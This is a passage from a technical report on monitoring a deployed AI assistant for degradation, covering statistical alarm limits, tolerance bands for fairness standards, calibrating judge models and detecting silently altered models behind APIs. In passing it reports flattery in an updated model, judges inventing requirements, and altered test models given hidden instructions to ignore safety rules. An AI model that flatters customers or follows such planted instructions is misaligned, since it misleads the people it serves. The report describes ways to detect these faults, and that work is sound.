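These alarms can all show that the assistant has probably changed. The supplier may accept a small change, though, and showing that a fall is too large takes a different test. Suppose the score has dropped by 5 points, with a standard error of 2, and the supplier tolerates a fall of 3. The drop is 2.5 standard errors from zero, and an unchanged assistant would produce one that large only 0.6% of the time. But the drop is only one standard error from the tolerance. If the true fall were exactly 3 points, a drop of at least 5 points would occur 16% of the time, so the supplier has good evidence that the assistant has changed but not that the fall exceeds the tolerance.

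*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, reports a regression only if the difference is statistically significant and larger than a fixed threshold. This filters out trivial changes, but the 5-point drop would meet both conditions. Showing that the true drop exceeds 3 points requires the whole confidence interval to lie beyond 3 points.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the score has fallen by at least 3 points unless the data rule this out. With a standard error of 2 points, the new score would have to be about 0.3 points above the baseline to pass at the 5% level, because 3 − 1.645 × 2 ≈ −0.3. A small test set therefore can't reliably show that an assistant is still good enough, even if the assistant has not changed.

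More runs make it possible to tell whether the score has fallen by more than the tolerance. With ten baseline runs and four new ones, the supplier's standard error is 0.6 points, and its tolerance corresponds to a true score of 89%. If the new runs average below 88%, the fall exceeds the tolerance, and if they average above 90%, it doesn't. An average between 88% and 90% is not enough evidence to tell.

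An equivalence test also rules out a large improvement. It requires the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely within the margin on both sides. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None had stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh calculates the number of questions needed from the share *d* on which the two models' verdicts differ and the margin *m*:

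$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.84)\sqrt{d}}{m}\right)^2$$

On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, verdicts typically differed on 14% of questions, so the formula gives 2,164 questions for a 2-point margin and 8,656 for a 1-point margin. These numbers are too low for the stated 80% power because the formula is for a one-sided non-inferiority test. An equivalence test can fail on either side, so the z-value for power should be 1.28 instead of 0.84, which raises the requirement for a 2-point margin to about 3,000 questions.

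A difference can also be real but harmless. *NOLLI* (2026), which tests models on puzzles in English and Korean, detected a difference between the two languages for four models, but it was at most 4.8 points, within the chosen margin of 10. Xu found something similar over time in a model, frozen since 2015, that predicts early repayment of American home loans. A test for any change signalled in April 2018 that the model's scores had become less informative, but a test against a preset tolerance raised no alarm through August 2025.

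The supplier has to choose its margin before it sees the results, because anyone who has the data can find a margin wide enough to make two systems "equivalent". *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates margins after the results are in, and states that they only rule out effects above a certain size.

### Placing amber and red limits

Manufacturers use wide limits because, as Maghsoodloo puts it in lecture notes on quality control, false alarms are "very expensive and disruptive". The cost of a false alarm to the supplier depends on how it responds. Rerunning the questions and reading the changed answers might cost £400, while moving all tariff enquiries to staff for a day might cost £4,000. Suppose a 2-point fall happens once every two years and costs £2,000 a week until the supplier notices it. The table gives the expected yearly cost of false alarms and late detection for different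 limits on a single weekly score.

| Limit | False alarms a year | Weeks to detect a fall to 90% | Yearly cost at £400 per false alarm | Yearly cost at £4,000 per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90.5% | 3.5 | 1.4 | £2,800 | £15,300 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 2.0 | £2,500 | £6,700 |
| 89.5% | 0.3 | 3.2 | £3,400 | £4,500 |
| 89% | 0.07 | 6.3 | £6,300 | £6,600 |

The cheapest limit is 90% when the response is inexpensive and 89.5% when it is expensive, which is the case for having two limits. An amber limit close to the baseline triggers a cheap investigation, and a red limit further away triggers costly action. The Basel "traffic light" used by bank supervisors also grades the response by colour. The conventional three-standard-deviation limit is the worst choice in the table for cheap investigations, because the supplier waits six weeks to save about one rerun a year.

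The supplier can improve on this by collecting more evidence after an amber alarm. If a Monday score falls below 90%, staff run the set four more times and average the new runs. If that average is below 88%, the result is red because the fall exceeds the 3-point tolerance. If it is between 88% and 90%, the result stays amber, and the owner investigates while the assistant keeps working. If it is above 90%, the fall is within the tolerance. Under these rules, if the assistant's true score had dropped to 87%, the result would be red in about 98% of weeks.

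Staff should not cancel an amber alarm because one rerun looks fine. If the true score is 90%, about half of all reruns will score above it. Staff should also spread the four reruns over more than one day if they can, since a temporary server problem could affect all the reruns done on the same day.

Questions where a wrong answer could injure someone need a stricter default. For these, the supplier can treat amber as red and restrict the assistant until the reruns show that it is good enough. If the approved version passed every question about gas leaks in all ten baseline runs, a single later failure on one of them is enough for red.

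Setting separate limits for each group of questions also helps catch faults that can be missed in the total. In one of Li's simulations, quality fell on a single topic. Separate monitors for each topic detected the drop, but a monitor on the pooled score never did, however many answers the stronger judge graded. More monitors mean more false alarms, so Li raises the threshold in proportion to the number of scores. To keep the combined chance of a false alarm within 5%, each of ten betting scores would have to reach £200 instead of £20.

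Real data show the same trade-off between false alarms and speed. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing medical risk models, tested several CUSUM limits on 48 simulated runs, each with a shift added partway through. Doubling the limit cut false alarms from 59 to 11. Detections fell only from 41 to 38, but the average delay rose from 1.5 to 2.9 testing periods.

How often to test depends on which faults the supplier fears most. Suppose it can do seven runs a week. It could do all seven on Monday and average them, or do one a day and use a CUSUM chart. If both schedules give the same number of false alarms a year, both detect a 2-point fall in a little under four days on average. But daily runs would catch a collapse to 80% within a day, while Monday runs could miss it for a week. Daily runs are therefore better, provided the supplier resets *h* for daily checks. Keeping the weekly value of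 2.52 would produce seven times as many false alarms a year.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* also calls for an extra check after major updates to the documents a model consults, such as the supplier's tariff guides. If the test questions change, *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) recommends freezing the new set and accumulating evidence again from scratch.

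## Tolerance bands for loosely specified standards

The limits described so far assume that staff agree on which answers are acceptable. They can agree on whether the assistant quoted the right exit fee, but other rules are less specific. The energy supplier's licence requires it to treat customers fairly, and its instructions might tell the assistant to avoid flattery, a fault that GPT-4o developed after an update in April 2025. Competent people disagree about whether some answers meet rules like these. Suppose a customer who owes £300 asks how to spread the payments, and the assistant explains the payment plan correctly but doesn't mention a cheaper tariff. One complaints handler would call the answer fair because it deals with the request, while another would call it unfair because a customer in debt shouldn't have to ask about cheaper tariffs.

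### Three sources of spread

If five people grade the same 100 answers for fairness, they will probably get five different pass rates, and each rate will change from one weekly test to the next. Some of this variation arises because the standard has several acceptable readings. Some comes from graders who overlook facts or apply their own reading inconsistently. The rest is sampling noise, since the assistant doesn't give identical answers on every run.

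A tolerance band should allow for the acceptable readings of the standard, because the supplier has no good reason to treat an answer as a clear failure if a competent person could defend it. The supplier should reduce grader error with clearer guidance and second opinions, since a band wide enough to absorb it would also hide real faults. More runs reduce sampling noise, but the band must still allow for what remains.

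When one grader marks an answer "fair" and another marks it "unfair", it can be hard to tell whether the standard allows both readings or one grader made a mistake. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) describes a form of grading that helps, in which raters select every rating they consider reasonable instead of choosing one. If two graders prefer opposite verdicts on the tariff answer but both mark "fair" and "unfair" as reasonable, the standard permits both. If each accepts only their own verdict, they need to discuss the case, and may find that one of them missed a line of the conversation. The supplier can also check graders for consistency by asking them to repeat a few old cases after two weeks and looking for verdicts they reversed without any new information.

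*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) measures a rule's ambiguity by the spread of verdicts among "reasonable interpreters", using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_y p_y \log_2 p_y$$

Here *p* is the share of interpreters who reach verdict *y*. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly between two verdicts. A four-to-one vote gives 0.72, and a three-to-two vote gives 0.97. The supplier can use the entropy to decide which parts of its guidance to clarify first.

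### From example cases to limits

The supplier's staff first write 100 example cases, each consisting of a customer's question and an answer the assistant might give. Some answers are good, some are bad and many are borderline. Five qualified people then independently grade every case as fair or unfair. The graders might be two complaints handlers, a compliance officer, a debt adviser and a specialist in services for vulnerable customers. At two minutes per case, the grading takes about 17 hours in total.

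Suppose all five call 72 of the answers fair and 8 unfair, and split on the other 20. Ten of the splits are four to one in favour of "fair". The other ten are three to two, six of them for "fair" and four for "unfair". On average, two graders then agree on 90% of the cases. But most of the answers are good, so graders would often agree even if they were guessing. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

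$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. These graders pass 85% of the answers, and two graders who each passed 85% at random would agree about 75% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75), or 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The graders discuss the 20 split cases. In nine of them, someone had missed a fact or the guidance had a gap. Once staff have fixed the guidance, all five graders agree on these nine cases, judging five answers fair and four unfair. They still disagree on the other 11 after hearing each other's reasons. The supplier uses the resulting 77 clear passes, 12 clear failures and 11 disputed cases as its grading guide.

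The guide will change while people are using it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade answers, but grading helps them work out what their criteria are. In the study, some criteria depended on the particular answers graders had seen. The graders should therefore finish the batch, settle the guide, and then grade the early cases again. If the supplier revises the guide later, it has to regrade the baseline too.

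Next, staff write 100 test questions that involve fairness and put them to the approved assistant ten times. They compare the answers with the guide and count an average of 85 clear passes, 11 disputed answers and 4 clear failures per run. A strict reader would score the assistant at 85% and a generous one at 96%.

The supplier can allow for both strict and generous readings by setting one limit on clear failures and another on disputed answers. It shouldn't simply make its band 11 points wide, because that would let the generous score fall from 96% to 85%, which means 15 clear failures instead of 4. The supplier uses the same guide every week, so the gap between strict and generous readers doesn't make the score vary from week to week.

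Each limit comes from the variation between baseline runs. Suppose two questions always produce a clear failure and ten others do so one time in five. The number of clear failures then averages 4 per run, with a standard deviation of 1.3. If the limit is two standard deviations above the average, seven or more clear failures count as a breach, which an unchanged assistant would reach in about 3% of weeks. If six questions always produce a disputed answer and ten others do so half the time, the same rule makes 15 or more disputed answers a breach, which happens by chance in about 1% of weeks. Together the two limits cause a little over two false alarms a year. Both are amber limits, so the first response is to rerun the questions.

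| Result | Clear passes | Disputed | Clear failures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline average | 85 | 11 | 4 | |
| Week A | 83 | 12 | 5 | Within the band |
| Week B | 77 | 19 | 4 | Amber for disputed answers |
| Week C | 85 | 4 | 11 | Amber for clear failures |
| Week D | 88 | 11 | 1, severe | Red |

In week C, seven debatable answers have become clear failures, but a supplier that counted only clear passes would see no change. In week B, eight clear passes have become debatable. None is a clear failure, but the assistant has started treating customers differently, and the owner should decide whether the company wants that.

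Severe failures of fairness need the same strict limit as wrong answers about gas leaks, usually zero. An example is threatening to disconnect a customer who has said that they depend on medical equipment at home. Giving such failures extra weight in an average is not enough. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026), a method for scoring models against any rulebook, gives a firm obligation a weight of 5 and a softer one a weight of 1.5, so four fewer soft violations more than make up for one new violation of a firm rule. The supplier might accept a limit slightly above zero if it launched the assistant knowing that the approved version had failed once in ten runs.

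### How a judge model distorts the score

Staff can't grade hundreds of answers every week, so most suppliers would use a judge model. A judge makes two kinds of error, rejecting good answers and accepting bad ones. If *θ* is the true pass rate, *q*₁ the share of good answers that the judge passes and *q*₀ the share of bad answers that it fails, the judge will on average report

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

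Suppose the true pass rate is 93.3% and the judge passes 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. It reports 0.933 × 0.95 + 0.067 × 0.20, or 90%. Solving for *θ* gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

$$\theta = \frac{p - (1 - q_0)}{q_1 - (1 - q_0)}$$

Here 1 − *q*₀ is the share of bad answers that the judge passes, so the example gives (0.90 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20), or 93.3%. To estimate *q*₀ and *q*₁, the supplier needs a calibration set, a fixed collection of answers that people have already graded.

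A 20% miss rate is realistic for a judge of bad answers. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 318 simulated contact-centre conversations with planted breaches of company rules. GPT-5, a 2025 model, caught 78% to 84% of the breaches, depending on the industry, and Gemini 3 Pro caught 91% to 95%. The breaches were unusually hard to spot, because the researchers looked for ones that another judge model had missed. GPT-5 both invented requirements, such as exact wording, for answers that followed the rules and accepted an assistant that kept talking when it should have transferred the customer to a person. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on 1,400 examples caught 87% to 89%, so a specialised judge may serve a supplier better than a larger general one.

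These error rates matter most for the zero limit. If the supplier has 20 questions that test for severe failures and the judge wrongly fails 5% of good answers, the judge will flag at least one good answer in 64% of weeks. It will also miss one in five real failures. With only 20 answers to read, a person should grade all of them every week.

The correction adds uncertainty. If the supplier has a judge grade 200 answers and calibrates it on 100 good and 100 bad examples, the corrected score has a standard error of 3.9 points, compared with 2.1 for the raw score. Lee and colleagues show how to divide the examples better. Most of the supplier's answers are good, so the judge's errors on good answers matter more, and the best division is about 164 good and 36 bad examples. That lowers the standard error to 3.6 points. If staff graded the 200 new answers themselves, the standard error would be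 1.8 points, but they would have to grade answers every week instead of grading the calibration set once. Lee and colleagues found the same trade-off on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to do better than using the same number of human grades directly on the test.

For the weekly comparison, the supplier can leave the scores uncorrected. An error in the calibration affects every week's corrected score in nearly the same way, so it has little bearing on whether the assistant has changed. The supplier does need to allow for this judge understating any change, since a true fall of 4 points lowers the reported score by only 3.

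The correction fails when the calibration examples differ from the answers being graded. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected scores were above 100% because the test questions were easier than the calibration set. The supplier could make the same mistake by calibrating on its borderline cases. If the judge passes only 85% of the good answers among them, a reported score of 90% becomes a "corrected" 108%. Disputed cases don't belong in the calibration set, since the formula requires every answer to have a correct verdict. Lee and colleagues state this assumption, treating human disagreement as absent or already resolved.

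The formula divides by the gap between the judge's pass rates on good and bad answers, so a small gap magnifies errors. The gap is 0.75 for the supplier's judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examined weaker judges, one of which had a gap on biology questions of 0.38 when grading one model's answers and only 0.09 when grading another's. A calibration based on one model's answers can therefore be wrong for another's. In one of the two subjects Fiedler examined, sharing a calibration made the better model look worse. If the provider moves the assistant to a new model, staff should add some of the new model's answers to the calibration set.

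Individual judges also score the same answer inconsistently. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), at least one in five ratings differed from the judge's most common score for that answer. Taking the median of several grades helps with random variation but does little about a misreading that the judge repeats each time. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that repeated grades add little when their errors are correlated.

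### When the judge changes

Suppose an update makes the judge pass only 90% of good answers instead of 95%. The reported pass rate falls from 90% to 85.3%, although the assistant hasn't changed. Correcting that score with the old calibration gives 87.1%, which increases the apparent fall from 4.7 points to 6.2. Reviewers can't identify the cause from the score alone, because an assistant whose true pass rate had dropped to 87.1% would also get 85.3% from the old judge.

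The remedy is to have the judge regrade the calibration set every Monday, before anyone looks at the assistant's score. The answers in that set and their human grades are fixed, so any change in the verdicts must come from the judge. On 164 good examples, a fall from 95% to 90% means about eight fewer passes. If eight verdicts change from pass to fail and none change the other way, the two-sided exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 1/128. With *q*₁ updated to 90%, the formula corrects the assistant's score from 85.3% back to 93.3%.

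The set of human-graded answers has to be large enough. With 200 answers and one regraded every fifth step, Li's monitor detected a new judge version in every run on one dataset and in 50 of 60 runs on a second. With 50 answers and a regrade every twentieth step, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. A small set can also lead staff to blame the wrong system. When Li simulated a much harsher judge, the alarm on the live scores usually sounded long before the alarm on the small set, and the monitor wrongly identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs.

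It is hard to predict whether a new version of a judge will be stricter or more lenient than the old one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of judge versions on student essays. Severity shifted in all five, sometimes in opposite directions within one provider's family of models. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* compared versions on research proposals. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on a set of 48 reference proposals, while a new version of Qwen was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than the old one.

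Recalibration can't correct for every change in a judge model. A new version of Gemma was stricter than its predecessor on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single adjustment could convert old scores into new ones. A new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of proposals the same score, although its written comments still varied between proposals. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* recommends recalibrating after a uniform shift, regrading everything or keeping the old judge if the new one ranks answers differently, and rejecting a judge that no longer separates good answers from bad ones. About 200 judge calls on reference cases are enough to tell which problem has occurred. The supplier should run this test while the old judge is still available.

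### Studies of written behaviour standards

AI companies face the supplier's problem on a larger scale. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how the companies want their models to behave. Both documents mix firm prohibitions with looser aims, such as being honest or rationally optimistic. Researchers who grade models against these documents have had to turn each aim into test questions and verdicts.

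*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) tested 16 models against three such documents, using 20 prompts for each of 118 statements, or 2,360 in all. It measured how often each company's model satisfied that company's own document, with another copy of the model as judge. Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%. These scores don't show which company's model behaves best, because each was following a different document. They also don't describe ordinary conversations, because the researchers chose prompts to draw out both good and bad behaviour. For a single statement, 20 prompts give a standard error of 9 percentage points at a pass rate of 80%.

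*SpecEval* also shows how a judge can follow a rule's wording and miss its purpose. Under OpenAI's rule on imminent harm, models were to try to prevent the harm but give only generic advice with a disclaimer. Judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, although the instructions could have saved a life. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the rule as well as the judges. If a supplier has people grade its example cases before it uses the judge, they have a good chance of finding such a problem.

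Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for gaps in the rules themselves. They generated more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between two values and put them to 12 models. They had three judge models grade 5,000 responses from OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Agreement among the judges, measured by kappa, was 0.42, lower than among the supplier's hypothetical graders.

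Most of those disagreements arose because the judges interpreted the Model Spec differently. In one case, a user asked for a bank's loan-assessment formula, and the model gave a simplified educational example. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted this, but o3 called it financial advice without the necessary disclaimer. No judge was consistently strict or lenient, so adding a fixed number of points to one judge's scores wouldn't have made the judges agree.

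The study also found that wide disagreement between models can be a sign of a faulty rule. All five OpenAI models broke the Model Spec in 9.7% of scenarios where their responses differed widely, compared with 0.7% where they responded alike. Some of the scenarios with differing responses exposed conflicts between rules, such as one to assume good intentions and another to withhold risky information. If the supplier's assistant keeps failing a fairness question whichever way it answers, staff should check whether two of its instructions conflict.

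*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a later OpenAI test that settles many of these questions in advance. It uses 596 prompts to cover 225 specific points in the Model Spec, and each prompt has a short note on what counts as compliance in that situation. People labelled sample responses as compliant or not, and the team investigated whenever the grader's verdict differed, since the note, the grader or the human label could be wrong. The grader scores each response from 1 to 7 five times, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as a pass. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The pass mark is a choice, and lowering it to 5 would have raised these rates or left them unchanged.

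Rhodes and Singer measured how much the choice of judge affects scores. They extracted 1,003 obligations from 11 documents, tested models on the roughly 400 that an AI system could follow or break in a single response, and had three companies' models judge a sample of the results. A single model's score varied by up to 22 points depending on the judge, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. On the firmest rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, GPT-4o's violation rate was 22.5%, 35.0% or 42.5%, depending on the judge. A tolerance of a few points is therefore useful only if the judge stays the same.

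There is some evidence that written standards can give definite answers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes a multiple-choice test based on a constitution for AI models, and a model shown the constitution chose the expected answer on 98.3% of 240 questions. Human reviewers checked some of the questions, but no two judged the same one, so the test can't show whether people agree on the answers. The test used questions with an intended answer, whereas Zhang and colleagues deliberately created conflicts between values. A supplier's real enquiries will include both kinds, so it needs to measure agreement on its own cases.

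### False precision and unstated tolerances

One objection is that numbers make a vague standard look more exact than it is. Rhodes and Singer publish a profile of several scores instead of a total because "one number hides how it was earned". Guo and Wolfe warn readers not to take their absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts don't reflect how often a situation arises or how much it matters. If the supplier told its board only that 96% of the assistant's answers are fair, the board wouldn't know that a strict but reasonable reader would put the figure at 85%.

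The score also covers only part of the duty. Under Rhodes and Singer's method, 68% of the obligations in AI companies' documents counted as ones an assistant could follow or break in a single response, but only 25% of those in financial conduct rules did. Most of the rest bind the firm as a whole. An energy supplier's duty of fairness likewise extends to its prices, bills and complaint handling, which test questions for an assistant cannot cover.

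A company without a stated tolerance still applies one. A manager who reads ten conversations, finds one doubtful and leaves the assistant running has decided that one in ten is acceptable. Next month, with more work or a more expensive repair, the same manager might accept two, and nobody else would see that the tolerance had moved. A written limit of six clear failures in 100 may be wrong, but it gives customers and regulators something specific to challenge.

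This is a good argument for using a band to decide when to investigate, because that requires a stable measure more than an exact one. A fixed guide, a fixed set of questions and a regularly checked judge provide that stability. The argument doesn't justify a precise claim about how fair the assistant is, so the supplier should report both 85% and 96% and describe the disputed cases. Staff should still correct every clear failure they find, even in weeks when the count is within the limit.

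Someone also has to decide which readings of fairness are acceptable, and people other than the supplier's staff have views on this. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, compared their views with its Model Spec and changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements. The supplier could put its 11 disputed cases to a panel of customers in the same way. If the panel persuades the supplier that people in debt should always be told about cheaper tariffs, the payment-plan answer becomes a clear failure, and staff have to regrade the baseline before the next Monday check.

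## Laboratory tests of methods for detecting changed models

The detection rates in the energy supplier's examples came from formulas. Researchers have also measured such rates directly by altering a model on purpose and counting how often a test raises an alarm. Some of these tests are behavioural, meaning they score answers for a quality such as politeness or accuracy. Others are fingerprint tests, which look for any difference in a model's output, including differences no customer would notice.

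### The behavioural shift audit

Richter, He and colleagues (2025) designed the test in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* for developers who keep training a model and want to know about side effects, and for regulators who have certified a model but can only send it prompts over the internet. The test sends each prompt to both the baseline model and the current one. A scoring program then scores each answer from 0 to 1, for example on how toxic (rude or hateful) it is.

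The test bets on the difference between the two sets of scores, like the betting scores used for repeated checks, but it learns how to bet as it goes. A small neural network *φ* converts each score into a number between −½ and ½. Training adjusts the network so that baseline answers tend to get higher numbers than current ones. A baseline score *b* and a current score *b′* together multiply the bettor's money by

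$$\frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

Suppose the network has learned to turn low toxicity scores into 0.2 and high ones into −0.2. The top of the fraction is then 1.4 if the baseline answer is polite and the current one is toxic, and 1 if both are polite. The bettor again starts with £1, and the test raises an alarm if that grows to £20.

The tolerance *ε* is the largest average gap between *φ*(*b*) and *φ*(*b′*) that the user will accept, whichever permitted network measures it. If the true gap is no larger than *ε*, the numerator averages at most 1 + *ε*, which never exceeds *e*^*ε*, so the expected multiplier is at most 1. The network learns only from earlier batches of answers, so a bet never depends on the answers that settle it. Ville's inequality therefore applies as before, and the chance of a false alarm stays within 5% however often the auditor looks.

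This guarantee requires fresh baseline answers as well as fresh current ones. If the supplier compared every week's answers with the same 200 stored ones, the network could learn the random peculiarities of those 200, and the money could grow even if nothing had changed. The supplier would have to collect thousands of baseline answers before the provider retired the approved version.

In the toxicity experiments, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights by fine-tuning them (training them further) on unsafe answers, and tested ten altered versions of each. With zero tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the audit detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that differed more. When they compared each original model with itself, the audit's false alarm rate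 stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts, while an ordinary test, recomputed after every batch, reached 8.3% for two of the three models. But each of these rates comes from only 24 runs, so 8.3% is two false alarms and the audit's highest rate, 4.2%, is one. The mathematical proof is therefore much better evidence for the guarantee than these runs are.

To test the tolerance, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of unrelated tasks, such as mathematics, translation and describing computer code. This raised its average toxicity, and one version became more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less. The researchers set *ε* to 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 and itself under different sampling settings. With that tolerance and 4,000 prompts, the test flagged all five versions in every run. Wider tolerances lowered the detection rate, which fell towards zero as *ε* reached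 a version's true distance from the original.

The translation experiments show how much the results depend on the tolerance. The researchers set it to the change caused by adding worked examples to the prompt. For the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, the examples raised the translation score, which measures overlap with a human translation, only from 0.168 to 0.177. The test then distinguished Llama from Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that scored 0.297, in nearly every run after 100 prompts. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, the examples raised the score from 0.079 to 0.121, so the tolerance was about eight times as wide. A larger Aya model scored 0.123, more than 50% above Llama without examples, yet the test raised no alarm in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. A deployer that bases its tolerance on a variation it considers harmless should first check how large that variation is.

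The tolerance is also hard to interpret, because *ε* isn't measured in percentage points. For some altered versions, the estimated distance from the original kept rising as the researchers added prompts, until they had used their whole collection. They therefore estimate *ε* with about as much data as the test will use.

Imperfect scoring is a smaller problem. With random noise added to the toxicity scores, detection took more prompts but eventually reached the same rate as without the noise.

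### Tests for any change at all

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, check whether a hosted model is identical to a copy that the auditor runs locally, so the test works only for models whose weights are public. The auditor sends 100 ordinary prompts to the service, once each, and runs each prompt 100 times on the local copy. The auditor then uses the local copy to score how predictable each answer is. The score is the average logarithm of each token's rank in the copy's list of likely next tokens, where a token is a word or piece of a word. If the two models are identical, the hosted answer's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the scores of the 100 local answers to the same prompt. The hosted answers' percentile ranks across the 100 prompts should therefore be evenly spread, which the auditor checks with a standard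 statistical test.

The researchers planted four kinds of change: quantised weights, hidden instructions to ignore safety rules, fine-tuning on 500 examples, and a different model. They also varied the share of requests that the altered model answered, and averaged the test's power over all shares from 0% to 100%. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 for hidden instructions and 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit quantisation. For 8-bit versions of two of the three models it was 0.05, no better than the intended false alarm rate. Moving an unaltered model to a different type of graphics chip raised an alarm in 5.8% to 9.4% of 500 trials, depending on the model. The highest of those rates is too far above 5% to be chance, so a change of hardware alone can trigger the test.

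Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use far less text. Some services return not only each token but also the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest candidates. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record these numbers, of which a service returns between 5 and 20. The numbers fluctuate even if the model is unchanged, partly because the servers process other customers' requests in the same batch. The method therefore averages each candidate's log probability over several requests, ten in the laboratory tests, and compares the averages *ā* from one period with the averages *ā′* from another:

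$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|\bar a_i - \bar a'_i\right|$$

Here *m* is the number of different candidates. To judge whether *S* is large, a program repeatedly shuffles the 20 replies into two random groups and recalculates *S*. If hardly any shuffle gives a value as large as the original, the model has probably changed.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark of 58 altered versions of each of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They trained some versions for between 1 and 512 extra steps, deleted weights from others and added random noise to the rest. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it finds stronger evidence of a change when comparing the original with a changed model than when comparing the original with itself. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, against 0.878 for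 asking 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for comparing the text of answers to 25 prompts. The confidence intervals of the first two figures overlap, so the average advantage of tracking over the algebra questions is uncertain. However, tracking was much more sensitive to some small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,000, while the algebra questions required the deletion of about one in 16 and the text comparison required the deletion of half.

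The methods differ much more in price. At the prices of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, a year of hourly sampling would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking, $146 with the text comparison and $332 with the algebra questions. These figures cover one reply per prompt each hour, but the laboratory tests used ten. An auditor spending $0.14 a year would therefore need ten hours to collect the replies for one side of a comparison. Collecting all ten every hour would raise the cost of log-probability tracking to about $1.40 a year.

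All the methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the model. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning. Access is also a limit, since only 23% of the working services that Chauvin and colleagues tried on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned log probabilities.

In a 2026 follow-up called B3IT, Chauvin and colleagues removed the need for log probabilities by looking for prompts where the model is almost undecided between two first tokens. If *g* is the gap between the model's raw scores for the two tokens and *T* is the temperature, the leading token's probability is

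$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

When two tokens have tied scores, each appears half the time. If an update creates a gap of 0.01 between the scores, the leading token's probability rises to 50.25% at a temperature of 1, a change too small for any practical test to detect. At a temperature of 0.001 it rises to 99.995%, so a reply that used to vary becomes almost constant. If one token already scored much higher than the other, a low temperature would hide the change, because the reply would be the same before and after the update.

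To find such prompts, the researchers send very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those whose replies vary. They record 50 replies to each of five of these prompts as a baseline, and each later check collects three replies per prompt, or 15 in all. On a version of TinyChange with nine models, this method scored an AUC of 0.90, and a year of hourly checks cost $2.20. The best alternative that also used only text scored 0.88 but cost $67. When the only change was a single step of fine-tuning, the researchers' method scored 0.87.

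The laboratory scores average the size of the shift over all five prompts. A simpler rule, raising an alarm whenever a token from the baseline fails to appear, would be unreliable with so few replies. A model evenly split between two tokens gives the same one three times in a row 25% of the time, so at least one of five such prompts would set off a false alarm in 76% of checks.

The search found no usable prompts for 22% of 131 commercial services. B3IT also relies on setting a very low temperature, which OpenAI doesn't allow for GPT-6 Astra.

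### Changes that affect only some requests

A reseller might send only part of its traffic to a cheaper model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, test for this by requesting random digits or strings, which each model generates with its own biases. They first collect samples from the genuine model and likely substitutes, then train a classifier to recognise replies untypical of the genuine model.

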